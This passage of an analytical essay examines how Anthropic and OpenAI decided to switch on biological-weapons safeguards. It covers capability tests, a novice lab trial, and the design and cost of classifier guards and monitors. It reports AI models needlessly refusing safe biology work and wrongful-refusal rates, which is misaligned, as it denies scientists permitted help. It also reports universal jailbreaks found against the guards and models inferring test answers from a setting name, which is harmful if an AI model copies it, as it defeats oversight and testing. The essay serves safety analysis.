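The safeguards had also changed substantially since April, when OpenAI was still "intensifying" its investment in them. If OpenAI had rated o3 as High, it could not have released the model until it produced a report showing that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. It rated o3 below High, so it did not need the report. By July it had tried early safeguards on o3 and extended them, and it could produce the report for the agent. In the comparison above, A had fallen a great deal, while p had perhaps risen slightly.

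That explanation fits the timing better than the test scores do, but it is an inference. No published document shows OpenAI delaying the designation until it was ready, and if the company had been determined to ignore the risk, it would not have put safeguards on o3. The new caution also did not clearly extend to the older models. In its July report, OpenAI still labelled o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, as "not a High capability model in biology".

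The critique also raised doubt about how much OpenAI had activated. The High standard calls for stronger security against theft as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI described its security in general terms, including access controls, monitoring and an insider threat program, but did not say outright that it met the standard. Anthropic's change to its insider rule drew attention partly because the written rule was precise enough for critics to notice the difference.

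### GPT-5 as practice

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and treated its reasoning version as High. OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it chose this treatment "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, possibly more capable updates. This time it did not rely on the argument from small steps.

SecureBio's tests for that release compared the public versions of GPT-5 and o3 directly. The human experts answered questions selected to match their knowledge.

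| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Work with human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not reported |

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even though it had found o3, which was about equally capable, to be below High. SecureBio also found the two models about equal in hands-on testing of their helpful-only versions. On a harder test that OpenAI had built from protocols scientists had used in their own laboratories and never put online, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point.

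GPT-5 is a clearer case of precautionary activation than ChatGPT agent. A model "on the cusp" of a capability has not, in ordinary usage, reached it. OpenAI could have classified GPT-5 as below High on that basis and still kept the safeguards on for practice. Anthropic had given the same reason for planning to use ASL-3. The reason is sensible, but it makes the label less informative, because someone who knows only that OpenAI treats a model as High can't tell whether OpenAI believes the model is dangerous or wants practice.

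Having just built safeguards for the agent also changed OpenAI's decision about GPT-5. Extending them to the new model would have taken less work than starting again, and leaving them off would have needed a public explanation. In the same month as GPT-5, however, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, without treating them as High.

### A routine rating by late 2026

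A year later, a High rating was no longer unusual. In August 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and gave free users a new default model. OpenAI treated both Sol and Luna as High in biology and chemistry.

The evidence was somewhat stronger by September 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, but the company still did not consider the model's classification settled. OpenAI determined in the summary of its findings that the model "reaches" High in biology and chemistry. In the detailed assessment, it concluded only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion".

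By this point OpenAI was publishing an "indicative threshold" for each test, which met part of the earlier complaint about unclear results. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four for High:

- On SecureBio's virology questions, it scored 55.8 percent against a threshold of 31.
- On the unpublished laboratory protocols, it scored 48.4 percent against 36.4.
- On tacit knowledge, it scored 63.3 percent against 80, but OpenAI counted it as passing because the score rose to 90 when refusals counted as correct answers.
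- On published protocols, it scored 41.4 percent against 54, or 45.4 with refusals counted as correct.

Counting refusals as correct is cautious because it treats the model as knowing anything it might have known but would not say, so safety training cannot make a dangerous model look harmless. It also means that one of the model's three passes depended on questions it refused to answer. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests the model passed were saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the results to be informative, and was considering dropping them.

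The new thresholds make the April 2025 decision look more doubtful. In SecureBio's tests, o3 had scored 42 percent on virology, well over the 31 percent that OpenAI later treated as a warning sign. That score alone would not have been enough to rate o3 as High, and OpenAI had not yet adopted the threshold in April. But the score supports the critics' view that OpenAI had not ruled out High for o3.

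Written tests were unlikely to settle the question, because OpenAI believes that learning practical laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice. In June 2025, it said it was investing in trials to see whether novices could complete harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help. By September 2026 it had some results but was still waiting for further evidence. The safeguards stayed on in the meantime, so OpenAI had little practical need for a final answer.

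The harder question in biology was now whether a model had reached the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra did not pass any of OpenAI's four tests for that threshold, although the company had found it to be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI called the passing scores preliminary and acknowledged that they were difficult to set. It had introduced three of the four tests for this model, replacing two older ones. One of the older tests was flawed because the name of a software setting let some earlier versions of the model work out how many correct answers each question had.

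OpenAI kept the same biological rating for its next flagship, released on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were both rated High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section of tests for High, so the company was still checking the lower threshold.

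SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the new model's biological ability and no distinct jump. SecureBio, an outside tester, considered a problem with the safeguards more important. When it tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

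## Does uncertainty about the tests explain these decisions?

Both companies said, roughly, that they acted early because they could not show that their models were safe, and because missing a real danger would be much worse than adding a needless safeguard. This is the p × H term in the comparison above.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the catastrophic risks from all its models, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If, for illustration, releasing a capable model without safeguards added one chance in 100,000 of a pandemic that costly, the expected harm would be $160 million. A developer that saw only a 10 percent chance that its model was that capable would still face an expected harm of $16 million. The developer would bear little of that harm itself, so the figure would affect its decision only as far as it cared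 about other people or expected to be blamed.

Adding an unnecessary safeguard is also the easier mistake to correct, because a developer can switch off a classifier guard within days but can't undo an attack. But Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, writes in a post for METR (2026) that a company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards later, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. By that reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept their ordinary safeguards and waited for better evidence, but only if they were confident that nobody would misuse the models in the meantime.

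They had limited evidence about that in 2025. More came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had disrupted several attempts that year to use its models for research that could aid biological weapons, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The five cases the company described suggest that some people will try, but not that the models would have determined whether they succeeded.

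When test results are unclear, the decision depends on what the developer has to prove. A company that requires proof of safety will add safeguards, while one that acts only on proof of danger will release the model as usual on the same evidence. Anthropic's policy required proof of safety. OpenAI's framework left the choice open, and OpenAI chose to add safeguards.

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, two outsiders, Ho and Berg (2025), reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still judged Anthropic's activation of safeguards largely justified, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

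### Why high scores don't settle the question

As with Anthropic's rule-out tests, a low score on a set of biology questions is reassuring, but a high score proves little. By 2025 the best models no longer scored low.

Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had scored close to the maximum on most of the public sets. Some of these sets also test skills very different from those needed to make a weapon. For example, a model that can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols may be of little help to an attacker who can look up the correct version.

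Experts disagree about how much this gap matters. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, as sceptics argue, even a model that answers every question correctly may not help a novice much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this obstacle may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can do difficult practical work, but producing a virus takes different skills from making an explosive.

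In 2024, Anthropic tried to test this directly with a small pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to provide strong evidence.

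Larger studies are easier to run when the tasks are done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher still on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. These effects are large, but the study did not test laboratory work such as keeping cells alive or assembling DNA.

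### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between late June and late August 2025.

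The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just put under ASL-3, and o3, which OpenAI had kept below High. They were tested without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous biology.

The five tasks were harmless but used many of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

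In the trial's main comparison, four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | Success with AI models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
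| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main result is very imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

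Other results favored the models. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on 21. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests the models probably helped a little, and that a very large average effect is unlikely.

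The top of that range is just below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had set as its limit of acceptable risk, but Anthropic's figure compares scores on written plans for acquiring a weapon, while the trial's compares success rates in the laboratory.

The trial could also overstate or understate the danger. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some of the work and asked no one to carry out the whole process. But participants had only eight weeks, and many did not use the models well. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial measured the average novice, whereas the danger may come from an unusually able and persistent one. Hong and colleagues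 warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

This is very probably the trial that Anthropic says it supported. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list both organizations among their funders and thank employees of Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. The study's purpose also closely matches Anthropic's description. Anthropic wrote as if the study had yet to gather its evidence, although the laboratory work had ended two weeks earlier, but a company blog post could easily be that far out of date.

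Industry funding is a reason to be somewhat cautious about a result that makes AI look less dangerous. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and they say the funders had no authority over the study's design.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

The trial appeared in February 2026, about nine months after the release of Opus 4. Preparing and running it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

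Six days after the date on the paper, Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and said in the announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It called biology an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.

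Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from the same month, says there was "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and the company's more advanced models. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, scored 0.91 on one of the long virology tasks, well above the rule-in line of 0.80. Anthropic still could not tell how much the model would help someone over months of real work. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be and could test its models only on substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

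The trial reduced some of the uncertainty. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of people with models to complete the core tasks, but about 5 percent did. For the models of mid-2025, p was probably lower than many people had feared. But Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before anyone could know that, and the trial did not bring p close to zero.

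### Why these models and not earlier ones?

Uncertainty explains why the companies could reasonably add safeguards. It is less good at explaining why they added them when they did.

Both companies already had doubts about earlier models, OpenAI about o3 and Anthropic about Sonnet 3.7. If doubt alone had been enough, they would probably have activated safeguards sooner. Their doubts may well have grown with each release, but a gradual increase doesn't determine which model to protect.

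Anthropic also treated doubtful results inconsistently after it activated ASL-3. According to its *Risk Report*, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any later model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. That rule is practical, but it compares later models with one whose own status was never settled. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the rule did not cover, scored 0.76 on one of the virology tasks, above the original rule-out line of 0.50. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 and described the catastrophic risk from its ASL-2 models as low because of their limited capabilities. It may have been right, since one test is only part of the evidence. But if Anthropic could reach that conclusion about Haiku 4.5 despite a doubtful score, it had some room to do the same for Opus 4.

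A rule that requires a developer to rule out a capability is therefore less strict than it sounds, because the developer still decides how much evidence is enough. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its formal tests could no longer rule out the next threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the company went ahead on the basis of a survey of its own employees. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. It found significant problems with the rigor of the analysis and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The claim may still be true, but the review shows that a company can accept evidence that an outside reviewer finds too weak.

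Biology is a milder example. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the experts needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But the reviewers worried that the conclusion depended on too few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They also thought Anthropic might have given the model too little computing power on one test, and criticized the company for not asking an outside group to check its assessment.

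Anthropic's early safeguards also had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these users, so the gap was less serious than turning the classifiers off for the general public. It may have been an oversight or a judgement that these users posed little risk. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic would accept no avoidable chance of catastrophe.

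The p × H explanation can still hold if the companies were weighing the risk against other factors, such as the remaining cost of the safeguards. But then uncertainty explains only part of their decisions, and those factors must explain the rest.

### Can a provisional label be a kind of avoidance?

A more suspicious reading is that leaving the finding open suited the companies. They could add safeguards and say they had acted responsibly, without announcing that they had built a product that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

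A firm finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would have changed little in practice for that model. Anthropic would have had to apply the same ASL-3 safeguards, though it would have lost the option of going back to ASL-2. The finding could have affected other models more, because it would have given everyone an example of what crossing the threshold looked like. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had to explain why models with similar results had not crossed it, and outsiders could have asked their rivals for the same explanation.

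Uncertainty about the tests might also have mattered politically. Anthropic says it originally saw reaching a threshold as the moment to add its own safeguards and use the evidence to urge governments and other developers to act. In practice, it found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case". A government can much more easily set aside a company that says it cannot rule out a danger than one that says the danger is present.

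Some of Anthropic's testing choices made a firm finding less likely. The company did not repeat the weapons-planning trial on Opus 4.6, explaining that it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it still has to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, because the result could change the safeguards. But the trial is also the test closest to the threshold's wording, and Anthropic stopped running it on the models most likely to have crossed the threshold.

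Even the original trial might have been unable to show the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, however dangerous the model was. The control group scored 25 percent, so fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125 percent. Ho and Berg noticed this and pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100.

Still, this differs from threshold avoidance as defined earlier, because the companies did not keep their models officially below the threshold. They gave up the main benefit of doing so, which is not having to add the safeguards. The suspicious reading is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to help pay for a laboratory trial that could have found a large effect, since a company determined never to learn the answer would have had little reason to support it. Employees of both companies also warned publicly that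 the danger might be real, so the provisional wording did not keep the subject quiet.

Anthropic also eventually set aside its original doubts, and by September 2026 it was treating newer models as having reached the threshold. By then, though, the safeguards were routine, and whether a model had reached the threshold made little difference.

The best reply to the suspicious reading is that precaution means acting before measuring. In the post for METR, Righetti argues that safeguards can take teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to find a serious danger will have to build them in a hurry or delay its products. A developer that starts early has time to refine them, as Anthropic had wanted. If Anthropic had waited for Hong's trial before strengthening Opus 4's safeguards, the model would have had only ordinary ones for about nine months, and the trial's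 result was unclear.

That reply justifies leaving the question open at release, but not indefinitely. A developer that activates safeguards first still has to test the model afterwards and be willing to change its mind based on the results. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using the results to check the quicker tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for these companies, and Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Developers should also consider in advance which results would make safeguards necessary. Otherwise, they can keep calling their safeguards provisional whatever the next trial finds.

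## Were the safeguards cheap to switch on?

Anthropic and OpenAI had doubts about their earlier models too, but by the summer of 2025 acting on such doubts was much less of a burden because both had already spent months building biological safeguards. That work reduced the remaining burden, A in the comparison above. The companies reported no total in dollars, but they did report figures for computing power, wrongful refusals and staff.

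### What Anthropic switched on

The classifier guards on Claude Opus 4 check conversations as they happen and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic backed them up with slower measures, including offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. Because no user is waiting for a reply, the monitoring can use more computing power and be more accurate, but it comes too late to block anything. Anthropic can also use it to see how often the guards stop harmless requests.

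A bug bounty program pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, and specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for others. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the guards within days or weeks.

Some scientists have good reasons to ask questions that the guards would block. Anthropic can exempt an organization from some of the guards if it already has a relationship with the organization, and the organization passes checks on its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt users and can turn the guards back on.

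The new security controls included limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large, so copying them under these limits would take a thief a long time, giving the security team longer to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. Many of its other new controls, such as blocking unapproved software on employees' laptops, were already common at companies that take security seriously.

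### How a classifier guard works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's guards. The method starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the guard should allow and block. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but relevant to the threat.

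A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples to produce more, and add imitations of known attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors instead of from customers' conversations. They then train a language model on the labelled examples until it can tell dangerous exchanges from harmless ones. If their view of the danger changes, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples, which makes the guard easier to update.

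In the 2025 design, one guard checked the user's request before the model answered, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the second guard estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a cutoff, the system stopped the answer. The researchers trained this guard to predict a complete answer's label from its beginning.

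A guard's cutoff largely determines how much it annoys people. A lower cutoff blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues looked for the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. In one set of long conversations, they let the guards raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points.

### What OpenAI switched on

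OpenAI built a two-stage monitor for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the content falls into one of OpenAI's categories of biological threat and whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. Using two stages saves money because the reasoning model, which costs more to run, examines only the conversations that the classifier passes on.

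OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical help with dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts that appear to be seeking a biological weapon. OpenAI can ban these users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. The process sent all the active red-teamers to high-risk review, and staff banned them all.

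OpenAI planned a trusted access program to give vetted customers in areas such as biodefense and the life sciences detailed answers on dual-use topics. The system would still block help with weapons. But OpenAI was still building the program when it released the agent, so at first the biologists most likely to trigger the monitor couldn't get this access.

### The price in computing power and refusals

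The first version of Anthropic's safeguards was far too strict for a commercial product. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that was set to resist attacks above all else, and it would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Their improved version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. These figures are dated and come from guards against chemical weapons on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not from the guards on Opus 4. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader rules, the guards wrongly flagged about 1.74 percent of traffic. A guard that covers more subjects tends to block more harmless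 requests, which may be one reason Anthropic's guards covered only biological weapons at first.

For Opus 4, Anthropic promised only "moderate" extra computing costs. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it had reduced false positives tenfold since first describing the guards, and by half since Opus 4. The quoted passage does not give the starting figure, but if it was the 0.38 percentage points in the research paper, the guards on Opus 4 wrongly stopped roughly one conversation in 1,300.

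The largest reductions in compute came after the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that also works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines the request and the answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

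| Version | Added computing cost | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Higher than the next version | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Research version, January 2025 | 23.7% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Guards on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "Moderate" | About twice the false positives of Sonnet 4.5 at its release |
| Redesigned guards, January 2026 | About 1% | Flagged 0.05% of traffic |

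The 1 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to Opus 4's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05 percent figure, about one exchange in 2,000, in a shadow deployment, where a guard scores real traffic without acting on it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also written in January 2026. He put the classifiers at close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models and said that they cut into the company's margins. Both figures could be right, because the same guard adds a larger share to the cost of running a cheap model than an expensive one, and Anthropic may not yet have been using the redesigned guards everywhere. Amodei also feared that rivals would drop their classifiers to save money, which makes sense only if the saving is big enough to tempt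 them.

When Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, it had a research version that added 23.7 percent to inference compute and early tests that suggested a moderate overhead. It did not know that the overhead would fall to 1 percent, so the 2026 figures cannot explain its decision.

### What OpenAI's error rates mean for biologists

OpenAI reported two measures of how well the second stage of its monitor identified dangerous content, but it did not publish a rate of wrongful refusals for ordinary requests.

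- **Recall** was 0.838. Of the test examples that biology experts had labelled as dangerous, the monitor caught about 84 percent and missed about 16 percent.
- **Precision** was 0.647. Of the examples that the monitor flagged, about 65 percent were dangerous by the experts' labels and 35 percent were not.

OpenAI made the test behind these figures deliberately hard, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that even specialists might find difficult to classify. Most questions from biologists are easier to judge. The figures therefore do not mean that 35 percent of biologists' questions went unanswered, or even that 35 percent of blocked questions were harmless.

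On the other hand, dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test, which lowers the monitor's precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 biology questions include ten dangerous ones, and that the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would block about eight of the dangerous questions and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the blocked questions would be harmless.

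Precision also doesn't reflect all the ways the monitor could hinder biologists. OpenAI counted a flag as correct if the content gave meaningful help with high-risk dual-use biology, and it acknowledged that this category could include work on vaccines and medicines. A vaccine researcher could therefore be denied an answer even when the flag was correct by OpenAI's definition. Trusted access would help with this problem, but a more accurate monitor would not.

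OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some safe uses. Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs tested the agent and reported 25 cases in which it seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology.

The first stage of the monitor makes mistakes too, but they matter less to users. About a quarter of the conversations it classified as biology were about something else. In those cases, OpenAI paid for an unnecessary second check, but the user could still get an answer.

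A developer can also make false positives less disruptive by offering another model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that when a filter stopped a conversation with Sonnet 4.5, the user saw an error message but could continue with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left at ASL-2.

### Staff time and delay

Anthropic needed many people to make the safeguards work, according to Karnofsky. Engineers had to build the safeguards into the systems that serve customers, keep them running quickly and cheaply, and update those systems whenever the safeguards changed. Other employees handled customer complaints about false positives and decided who should get exemptions. Anthropic also had to make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same safeguards.

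Much of this work fell to busy people with other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with several departments to keep them coordinated. Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security work also took staff. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, at the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need. It would have employed many of them even without ASL-3, since any company with valuable secrets needs security staff. Karnofsky worries that concentrating on model weights and outbound data may have led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

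How hard the security standard was to meet also depends on how one reads it. Some people thought ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the easier reading, which leaves out sophisticated insiders, even without its limits on outbound data. Anthropic settled on the easier reading when it changed its rule on insiders that May, which is partly why compliance was manageable.

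Rewards for outside testers were a minor expense. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in total for an estimated 4,700 hours of attacks on their prototype. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of the 2025 safeguards.

A delay could have been far more burdensome, but neither company's launch report mentions one. Anthropic's later experience with Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of what a delay might have involved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company released that model with a crude guard that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic updated the guard and reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests, but Fable 5 was still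 not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic thus avoided a delay by accepting many more false positives, and biologists bore much of the burden. A, as defined earlier, counts only the developer's own losses. It includes a scientist's lost time only if the scientist cancels a subscription or the company cares about the inconvenience.

### Did past spending distort the decision?

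A sunk cost is money a company has spent and cannot get back. People use the term in two arguments about decisions, only one of which describes a mistake.

The sunk-cost fallacy is letting past spending influence a choice that should depend only on its future consequences. For example, a person might sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, even though the money is gone whether they stay or leave.

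Past spending can also validly help explain a decision, because it can reduce the remaining cost. Someone who has already bought a bicycle has a good reason to cycle to work, because the trip now costs almost nothing. The reason would be just as good if the bicycle had been a gift. Likewise, a developer that has finished its safeguards is right to ignore what they cost to build and compare their benefits with the cost of running them.

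The evidence fits the second explanation better. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran its new safeguards on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need them, and paid outsiders to attack them, so by May it had done a good deal of the building and testing. Anthropic said it decided early so that it could refine the protections before it needed them, but that reason would apply equally to safeguards that had cost nothing.

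Anthropic kept open the option of going back to ASL-2, which a company desperate to justify its spending would have been less likely to do. It was also willing to abandon old work on the guards, and within a year its researchers had replaced the pair of separate guards with the two-stage design.

OpenAI's preparations look similar. By July 2025 it had put more than a year of effort into biological and chemical safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute had begun testing an earlier version of the safeguards on o3. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, all of which OpenAI patched.

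None of this rules out the sunk cost fallacy. Once safeguards are cheap to run, a company will switch them on whether it is being sensible or just hates to waste its work. Those motives would lead to different choices only if the safeguards were finished but still too expensive to use, and neither company discussed here was in that position in 2025.

The low remaining cost of the safeguards in May explains why Anthropic kept to its plan to use ASL-3 better than it explains why the company made the plan. When Anthropic first planned to use ASL-3, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it already had the research on classifiers but still had to do much of the work of putting them into a product.

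### The same model at three prices

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Three developers have identical models and test results, and each puts p, the chance that its model has the dangerous capability, at 10 percent. Each expects a loss, H, of $300 million if it releases a dangerous model unprotected. For simplicity, early activation doesn't affect reputation or legal position, so R and G are zero. The expected benefit of the safeguards is 10 percent of $300 million, or $30 million.

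The first developer has already spent $40 million building safeguards. The second has not started. The third cannot build adequate safeguards in time, so it can meet the standard only by withholding the model.

| | Already built | Not yet built | Impossible to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost still to pay | $0 | $40 million | Not applicable |
| Sales lost to delay or withholding | $0 | $12 million | $2 billion |
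| Running costs and lost customers | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |
| **Total remaining cost (A)** | **$8 million** | **$60 million** | **$2 billion** |
| Expected benefit | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Activates early? | Yes | No | No |
| Value of p at which activation pays | Above 2.7% | Above 20% | None |

Only the first developer activates the safeguards, although all three know the same things about their models. An outsider who saw only the decisions might conclude that the first had found more worrying evidence or had a stronger conscience. On these numbers, the third developer would not find it worthwhile to withhold its model even if it were certain the model was dangerous, because H is smaller than the lost sales. A developer that cared more about harm to other people would have a larger H and might decide differently.

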